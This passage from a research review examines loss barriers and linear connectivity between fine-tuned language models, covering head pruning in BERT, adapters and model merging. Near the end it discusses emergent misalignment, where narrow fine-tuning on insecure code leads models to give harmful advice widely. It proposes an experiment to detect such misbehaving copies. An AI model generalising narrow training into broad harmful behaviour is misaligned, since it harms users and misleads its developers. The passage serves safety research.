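| Layer 2 head 5, layer 3 head 7 and layer 4 head 0 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |

Removing one of the core's heads, in layer 4, nearly halved accuracy on the HANS examples that swap subject and object, and removing three early heads reduced it to almost zero. If the core only produced the shortcut, removing its heads should have raised accuracy. A possible explanation is that later heads depend on the core. To notice that "doctor" has moved from subject to object, a network must first match the two occurrences of "doctor", and a head that finds repeated words does that.

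Bhaskar and colleagues describe the combined effect of the three heads as more than the sum of their separate effects. This holds on swaps, where the separate losses add up to 75.8 points and the combined loss is 83.1, but not on the "if" clauses, where the separate losses add up to 21.1 points and the combined loss is 12.9. The interaction is therefore clear only for word overlap.

The name "heuristic core" may also be too strong for these three heads. Without them, the model still follows the overlap rule, answering "entailed" on more than 96% of the swapped pairs. Other parts must be able to produce the shortcut, perhaps the feed-forward layers, which pruning never removed. The experiment shows that the model needs these heads to follow the better rule, but not that it needs them for the shortcut.

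The late heads behave differently. Removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy by 8 points on the "if" clauses and by 5 points on the clauses after verbs, so this head seems to push the model toward the shortcut on those pairs. This fits the stitching results, in which good and bad copies became incompatible only in the last layers.

### Other tasks and models

Bhaskar and colleagues found a similar pattern on duplicate questions. Eight attention heads survived in every subnetwork of a BERT fine-tuned on QQP, and five of them are also in the MNLI core. Removing layer 4, head 0 lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by only one point, but lowered it from 14.8% to 3.3% on the non-duplicates in PAWS-QQP. Because these five heads matter for both tasks, they may already match repeated words in pretrained BERT. If so, every fine-tuned copy inherits them, whichever cluster it ends up in.

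In RoBERTa, 11 heads were common to all 12 subnetworks with half their parts removed. The full model was far better than BERT on HANS, with 99.4% on swaps, and its subnetworks ranged from 46.0% to 87.0%. Removing a single core head had smaller effects than in BERT. The largest effect came from removing head 11 in layer 6, which reduced accuracy on premises with an extra phrase from 93.2% to 73.9%. The effective size again increased as the model learned to generalise.

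GPT-2, a model that reads text only from left to right, fits the account less well. The full model did poorly on the difficult HANS cases, scoring above 30% only on those with "if" clauses. The subnetworks' average accuracy on the difficult cases rose from 26.9% with 40% of parts removed to 33.9% with 60% removed, but it fell by 12 to 13 points on two kinds of pair where "entailed" is correct. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 also learned shortcuts for recognising pairs that are not entailed. A simpler possibility is that the smaller subnetworks answer "entailed" less often, which would raise one score and lower the other even if they had learned no better rule. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that models with seven billion weights or more may generalise differently.

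### How this fits with the clusters

The clusters and the shared heads seem to support conflicting explanations. Copies in separate basins have presumably found rival solutions to MNLI. But if a copy that generalises contains the same core as one that doesn't, the better solution extends the worse one. In that case, the smaller cluster consists of copies that did not learn the extension, which would also fit the drift of borderline QQP copies from the smaller cluster to the larger one during training.

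The two claims do not strictly conflict, because the competing-subnetworks hypothesis concerns parts of one network and the clusters are groups of different networks. All the copies could share the early word-matching heads and still add late heads that don't work together. The copies might have rival late heads, or one copy might have late heads that the other lacks. Most of the evidence fits both readings, since either way the early layers would be interchangeable and the late layers would be incompatible. The smaller cluster's advantage on constituent pairs looks like evidence for rival heads, since a copy that only lacked heads should not do better. But some subnetworks of a single BERT also beat the full model on constituent pairs, and Juneja and colleagues explain the difference between clusters by an extra shortcut that the larger cluster acquired, which fits the reading that one copy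 has heads the other lacks.

The barrier is harder to explain by a lack of extra heads alone. Under that explanation, copies in the larger cluster must have extended the core to very different degrees, yet the barriers between them are mostly small. Something else must separate the smaller cluster, and incompatible late layers are a plausible cause. Blending only the last three layers of two copies while keeping the other nine fixed would show whether the barrier comes from those late layers.

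Bhaskar and colleagues' model cannot show whether one solution extends the other or the two are competing solutions. It scored 86.7% on subject-object swaps, while the best of the hundred copies scored 66%, so it is a poor guide to the copies that do badly. A direct test would be to prune several copies from both clusters with the same procedure. Pruning five copies from each cluster, with 12 seeds per copy, would take about 180 GPU hours at the 90 minutes per run that Bhaskar and colleagues report. If one solution extends the other, the same core heads should survive in both clusters, and the copies in the larger cluster should need additional heads to keep their HANS accuracy. If the solutions are competing, copies in the same cluster should depend on the same heads for MNLI accuracy, and those heads should differ between clusters.

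Effective size on HANS would be less useful in this test. A heavily pruned network that nearly always answers "entailed" can easily match a copy that scores 5% on HANS-LO, so the copy's effective size would be small on either reading. Finding the same heads in both clusters would not be conclusive, because all the copies start from the same pretrained BERT and fine-tuning may have given a head a different function in each cluster. To test for this, the surviving heads could be exchanged between two copies, one from each cluster. If MNLI and HANS-LO accuracy stayed the same, the heads would have the same function in both copies.

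## Tests on larger language models and adapters

The smaller BERT has 110 million weights and picks from a fixed list of answers, while current language models have billions of weights and write text. Developers often adapt these larger models by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how models behaved along straight lines between models adapted in such ways. Most tracked accuracy or how strongly a model showed a trained behaviour, whereas Juneja and colleagues tracked loss, so the barrier sizes are not comparable.

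In these tests, two runs of the same training recipe were nearly always connected, but so were some models that follow different rules. The lack of a loss barrier between two models is therefore weak evidence that they share a rule.

### Adapters and merged models

An adapter is a small set of new weights that an engineer adds to a model and trains while the original weights stay frozen. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, LoRA uses

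W + BA

instead. B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one, and their shared inner dimension r, the rank, is small. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights, and a LoRA of rank 8 adds only 65,536.

Researchers can interpolate linearly between two LoRA adapters by blending either the products BA or the B and A matrices separately. Blending the matrices separately has the same problem as averaging query and key weights. Two adapters can have the same product but factors of opposite sign, in which case the halfway blend has no effect. A barrier found this way may therefore come from how the products are factored rather than from the rules the adapters learned.

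The shift adapter avoids this problem. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) train one vector per layer and add it to the model's internal state at every position, for every input. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, this takes about 40,000 trained numbers, against 9.2 million for a LoRA of rank 8. Over 18 models and 17 tasks, the two adapters were almost equally accurate (74.6% and 74.5%, against 62.0% without an adapter).

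Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one model without further training. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that barriers matter for merging because blending the weights of models that lie in one connected region does not raise the loss. The simplest merge, a model soup, is a plain average of the weights. Wortsman and colleagues introduced it in *Model soups* (2022), where they averaged fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model and found that the average performed at least as well as its members.

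That is an early result, and at the time averaging worked less well on text than on images. The BERT clusters may explain why. If 12 of 100 copies belong to the smaller cluster, five copies picked at random come from both clusters about 48% of the time, and the average of such a mix lies partway up the barrier. Nobody has shown that this caused the weaker results on text.

Task arithmetic is a more ambitious kind of merge. It subtracts the weights of a starting model from those of each fine-tuned model, which gives one "task vector" per model, and then computes

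starting model + λ × (sum of the task vectors).

With four models, λ = ¼ gives their average. With λ = 1, the result lies outside the region between the models, so flat loss along the lines between them doesn't guarantee that the resulting model works.

### Two seeds of the same behaviour

Gröger and colleagues tested lines between shift adapters on models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights. For each behaviour, such as answering in French, in bullet points or like a pirate, they trained several adapters with different seeds. They then blended two of these adapters at five evenly spaced points along the line between them and scored how well the answers matched the behaviour.

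They did this for 369 lines over ten such traits. At the worst point between the two ends, the blend kept a median of 100% of the adherence that the ends had gained over the base model. The lowest figure for any trait was 96%, for answering in one word. For five behaviours in which the model applies a rule to the input, the median was 98%, and the lowest was 90%, for a letter cipher. A line from a trained adapter toward a random vector of the same size kept none of that gain.

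A minority cluster may not show up in a median. Among the BERT copies on MNLI, only about 21% of pairs have one member in each cluster, and barriers on a fifth of the lines would leave the median unchanged. However, no model had an average barrier above 0.019 on the adherence scale, where trained adapters for four of the traits averaged 0.43. If a fifth of one model's lines had barriers and the rest had none, those barriers could average at most about 0.1.

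The adapters connected even when their vectors pointed in quite different directions. In one model, the vectors from two seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A halfway blend contains half of each vector, and half of one vector alone is too weak. Halving the vectors for four traits cut average adherence from 0.43 to 0.08. The two halves must therefore add up to the effect of one full vector on the same behaviour.

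By this reasoning, a line between two different behaviours should fail in the middle, because the push toward each behaviour is only half as strong there. Gröger and colleagues drew such lines for selected pairs of behaviours and plotted adherence to the first behaviour. These plots can't show whether connected models may behave differently. If adherence stays high, the two ends share the behaviour. If it falls, the ends differ, but the plot has no second measure, such as the loss on a shared task, to show whether they are connected.

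Their other measurements suggest that different behaviours interfere with each other. Adherence to a trait halved when they rotated its vector 44° toward a random direction or 26° toward another trait's vector. Averaging adapters trained for different behaviours lowered the score below that of the base model.

The region that produces a behaviour also seems to widen as a model is trained. Gröger and colleagues used public checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-7B to measure planes through three adapters trained for the same behaviour with different seeds. The share of the plane with at least half of the peak adherence was 0.13 after 449 billion tokens (word pieces) of pretraining, 0.40 at the end of pretraining, and about 0.8 after the further training that turns the model into an assistant. This fits the argument that longer pretraining brings fine-tuned copies together, although the assistant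 training widened the region as much as the last part of pretraining did.

These results have limited bearing on shortcuts, because adherence measures what the training taught, while HANS measures behavior that MNLI training leaves open. A shift adapter also has little room to learn its own rule, since it adds the same vector to every input and the frozen model computes every difference between answers. Adapters trained with two different seeds may agree because both switch on an ability that the model already had. LoRA adapters can add more than shift adapters. At an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, they could make the model answer in 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while shift adapters managed 7 or 8. Interpolating between LoRA adapters at such a checkpoint would be a harder test.

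### Connected models with different rules

*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) reports a test closer to the BERT experiments. Its model, Laya, has 421 million weights and builds on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. Laya reads a text, a question and a list of options, each with a name and a written description, and chooses an option in one pass without generating text. The researchers fine-tuned four copies with different seeds on 2,818 synthetic examples and tested them on 743 English questions. A language model wrote the examples and supplied the labels.

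They measured accuracy at eleven points on the line between two of the copies. Both ends scored 92.6% and the lowest blend 91.9%, a barrier of 0.7 percentage points, or about five questions, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.5. The interval excludes zero, but the lowest of nine blends will often fall a little below the ends by chance, even if the true accuracy is the same all along the line. The low point was also only a tenth of the way from one copy to the other, where one wouldn't expect a ridge between two basins. On a line between two copies trained with a different recipe, the barrier was 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 0.8.

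Khan and colleagues also averaged each of the six pairs of the four copies. The averages were 0.4 points more accurate than their members, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.9. These results show no sign of clusters, but if the proportions were the same as for BERT on MNLI, all four copies would fall in the larger of two clusters 60% of the time.

The blends' choices also fell between those of the two copies. The copies chose different options on 8.3% of 1,065 decisions. The halfway blend differed from one copy on 4.2% and from the other on 4.7%. These add up to 8.9%, only slightly more than 8.3%, so the blend chose an option that neither copy chose on at most about eight decisions.

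The copies differed much more on a test that Khan and colleagues call swap-name accuracy. It pairs the options' names with the wrong descriptions, so a model that relies on the names will usually choose wrongly. Relying on names is a shortcut, like relying on word overlap, because the names and descriptions agree on ordinary questions. Three of the four copies scored 32.7%, 37.1% and 44.8% on 951 such swapped questions. Copies trained by the same recipe therefore relied on the shortcut to different degrees, although there was no clear barrier between them.

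The researchers then trained a specialist on the same examples plus copies of some of them with new or misplaced option names. It scored 82.3% on the swapped names, against 32.7% for the first ordinary copy. Ordinary accuracy had no barrier on the line between these two models (−0.6 points, interval −1.3 to 0.5), so a model that mostly follows the names and one that mostly follows the descriptions are connected.

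Khan and colleagues report a barrier of 6.8 points in swap-name accuracy on this line, but it results from how they define a barrier. They subtract the lowest blend's accuracy from the unweighted average of the two ends, 57.5%. The lowest blend scored about 50.7%, 18 points above the worse end, and the halfway blend scored 70.9%. Accuracy rose quickly from the start of the line. The older definition of a loss barrier has the same flaw.

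This pair is a better example of connected models with different rules than the constructed cases in which two linear models use different features, because ordinary training produced both models. It contradicts the view that connected models share a rule, but not Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, which concerns only pairs with a barrier. However, accuracy is a coarser measure than loss, so there could be a small loss barrier where the blends still choose the right options but with less confidence.

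Distance would not have revealed the difference either, because the specialist was only 1.08 times as far from the ordinary copy as two ordinary copies typically are from each other. Khan and colleagues estimate that only about 3% of the squared length of a specialist's task vector reflects its recipe and the rest is seed noise. On BERT, by contrast, Euclidean distance predicted HANS-LO accuracy almost as well as the convexity gap.

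Generative models may offer similar examples. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues from linear connectivity that blending an "Instruct" model with a "Thinking" model can produce working models. If so, the two models would be connected even though they answer in very different ways.

Khan and colleagues trained five specialists. Besides the one for names, one learned a set of labels for personnel requests, one learned to resist misleading instructions planted in the text, and one learned to handle long texts full of filler. The fifth was trained without shuffling the answer options. When the options were reordered, it changed its answer on more questions than the ordinary copy did, so the researchers left it out of their main merges. They merged the other four in several ways, and the table compares these merges with a single model trained on all the data. "Gain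 kept" is the average share of each specialist's improvement over the ordinary copy that survives.

| Method | Gain kept | Change in ordinary accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four (λ = ¼) | 52% | +1.7 |
| Sum of the full task vectors (λ = 1) | 42% | −9.0 |
| TIES, usual setting | 64% | +1.5 |
| DARE, half of each vector dropped (λ = 1) | 44% | −9.6 |
| One model trained on all the data, two seeds | 120% and 116% | +0.3 and +0.9 |

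TIES keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, chooses one direction for each weight where the vectors disagree, and averages the changes that agree with it. DARE sets a random share of each vector to zero and scales up the rest. Averaging did not hurt ordinary accuracy but kept only about half of each skill. Adding the task vectors in full damaged the model, even though none of the lines from the ordinary copy to the specialists had a clear barrier in ordinary accuracy. An engineer can infer from a flat line that a blend will probably work on ordinary inputs, but not how much of each model's rule the blend will keep.

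### Adapters trained in different languages

Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, found a clearer break, but between adapters trained on different data. For each of three generative models with eight or nine billion weights (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2), they trained one LoRA adapter on 5,000 English examples of a task and another on 5,000 examples in a second language. They blended the two adapters in steps of a tenth and tested every blend in the second language.

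The tasks were natural language inference in nine languages, question answering in eight, and school mathematics in nine. The metric was accuracy for inference and F1 for question answering. Most lines were flat, so an adapter trained in English worked about as well in the second language as one trained in that language. The inference result doesn't show whether the adapters rely on word overlap, because the test set is ordinary, not a diagnostic set like HANS.

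On mathematics, Lee and colleagues kept a combination of model and language only if the second-language adapter beat the model without an adapter. Only four of the 27 combinations qualified, which were Bengali on Llama 3.1 and Bengali, Swahili and Thai on Qwen3. In the other 23, fine-tuning had lowered accuracy. For Llama 3.1 in Bengali and Qwen3 in Thai, the English and second-language adapters were about equally good, and accuracy dipped between them. For Qwen3 in Bengali and Swahili, accuracy rose steadily from the English adapter to the second-language one.

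Lee and colleagues count all four as disconnected because they call a pair connected only if there is no dip along the line and the English adapter is as good as the other. A steady rise fails only the second requirement. By the usual definition it need not involve a barrier, and it may just mean that the English adapter is worse at Bengali or Swahili mathematics. Only the two dips are therefore evidence of a true barrier on mathematics.

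Even the dips may have a simpler explanation. A halfway blend contains half of each adapter, and if the two halves don't reinforce each other, the result is a weaker adapter that performs more like the original model. The selection makes such dips more likely because it keeps only the combinations in which an adapter helps. In those four combinations, the second-language adapter raised accuracy by 8 to 30 points, so weakening it could lower accuracy a lot. Scaling a single adapter down to half strength and measuring its accuracy would show how much of the dip comes from this. Blending LoRA factors separately could also produce a dip, though the flat lines on the other tasks suggest that it usually doesn't.

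To find the layers responsible, Lee and colleagues trained the English adapter further on 500 mathematics examples in the second language, changing only the first, middle or last third of the layers. Changing either the first or the middle third made most of the lines flat, while changing the last third helped least. There is no general rule about where in a network such differences lie. In the BERT copies that did well or badly on HANS-LO, the incompatible parts were the last layers. In Laya, by contrast, copying the lower half of the specialist's network into the ordinary copy kept 78% of the gain on swapped names, and copying the top quarter kept 5%.

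The researchers also tried to remove the break without labelled examples in the second language. Training the middle layers on 500 more English mathematics examples lowered the average barrier from 0.102 to 0.084 and raised average accuracy from 46.8% to 47.8%. Training the early layers on ordinary text in the second language lowered the barrier to 0.086, but accuracy fell to 45.6%. Both methods left more than four-fifths of the barrier.

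The barrier in this study, where there is one, tracks whether a skill learned in English carries over to another language. The two adapters differ in the language of their training data, which the experimenters chose. The BERT copies were trained on the same data and differed only in random seed, so barriers between them can indicate a choice that the data left open. Lee and colleagues don't test for such a choice.

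### The missing experiment

As far as we know, nobody has measured the barriers between all pairs of many fine-tuned copies of a modern generative model and compared them with a diagnostic behaviour, though the literature on merging is large and we may have missed such a study. The nearest we found is *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), which studies networks whose layers each contain several alternative subnetworks. It measures the barriers between all six pairs of four trained models, including versions of GPT-2, and reports the average alongside ordinary loss and accuracy, but an average can't show whether the models form clusters.

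Part of the reason is cost. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which studies cognitive biases in language models, notes that comparisons across many seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, and uses three seeds. Another reason is that research on connectivity has concentrated on classifiers, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* points out.

The gap matters most for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. At least two rules, "write insecure code" and "do harm in general", fit such training data equally well, just as word overlap and grammar both fit most of MNLI. We know of no study that has tested whether a loss barrier separates copies that follow the first rule from copies that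 follow the second.

One could run the experiment as follows.

1. Take one pretrained generative model and fine-tune 40 copies on the same narrow data, changing only the seed. If a minority cluster held 12% of copies, as with BERT on MNLI, the chance that all 40 would miss it is under 1%.
2. Measure the loss on held-out examples of the narrow task at nine blends between every pair of copies. That is 780 pairs and 7,020 blends. With LoRA, blend the products BA and not the factors.
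3. Compute the convexity gaps and sort the copies into clusters without looking at their behaviour elsewhere.
4. Score every copy on the diagnostic behaviour, such as the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions.
5. Check whether the clusters predict that share for copies left out of the analysis, and whether they do so better than Euclidean distance or the ordinary loss.

All copies should use the same learning rate and batch size. Zhang, Theus and colleagues found that models trained on different tasks with moderately high noise merged best with one another but became less compatible with models trained at other noise levels. Mixing settings could therefore create barriers unrelated to the rules the copies learned. Running the experiment both with LoRA and with all weights trainable would show whether freezing the original weights prevents clusters.

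The copies must also differ on the diagnostic behaviour, or there is nothing to predict. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) has a task that needs little compute and would suit a first trial. It fine-tunes Pythia models on invented facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in, and then asks for the country of people for whom training never combined the two facts. Models with 410 million weights that differed only in their pretraining seed scored from 0.30 to 0.54 after the same fine-tuning.

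Those models can't serve as the 40 copies, because Li and Shen found large barriers between separately pretrained Pythia models even before fine-tuning. A researcher could instead fine-tune 40 copies of a model that scored high and 40 copies of one that scored low. If the copies of each model scored almost the same, pretraining would have determined the rule they use, and there would be no differences for the barriers between copies to explain. If the scores varied, the researcher could compare them with the barriers.

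The measurements are practical on small models. The BERT measurements took 83 seconds per pair, so 780 pairs would need 18 GPU hours at that rate. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same number of pairs would need about 67 GPU hours for the 410-million-weight Pythia and about 1,300 for a model with eight billion weights, not counting fine-tuning.

The results on Laya make it more likely than it seemed after the BERT study that the loss stays flat along the lines between copies that misbehave to different degrees. In that case, barriers would not show which copies to distrust. If the copies instead fell into clusters that matched their behaviour, the BERT finding would extend to at least one modern generative model, and a researcher could separate the two kinds of copy before knowing which questions expose the difference.
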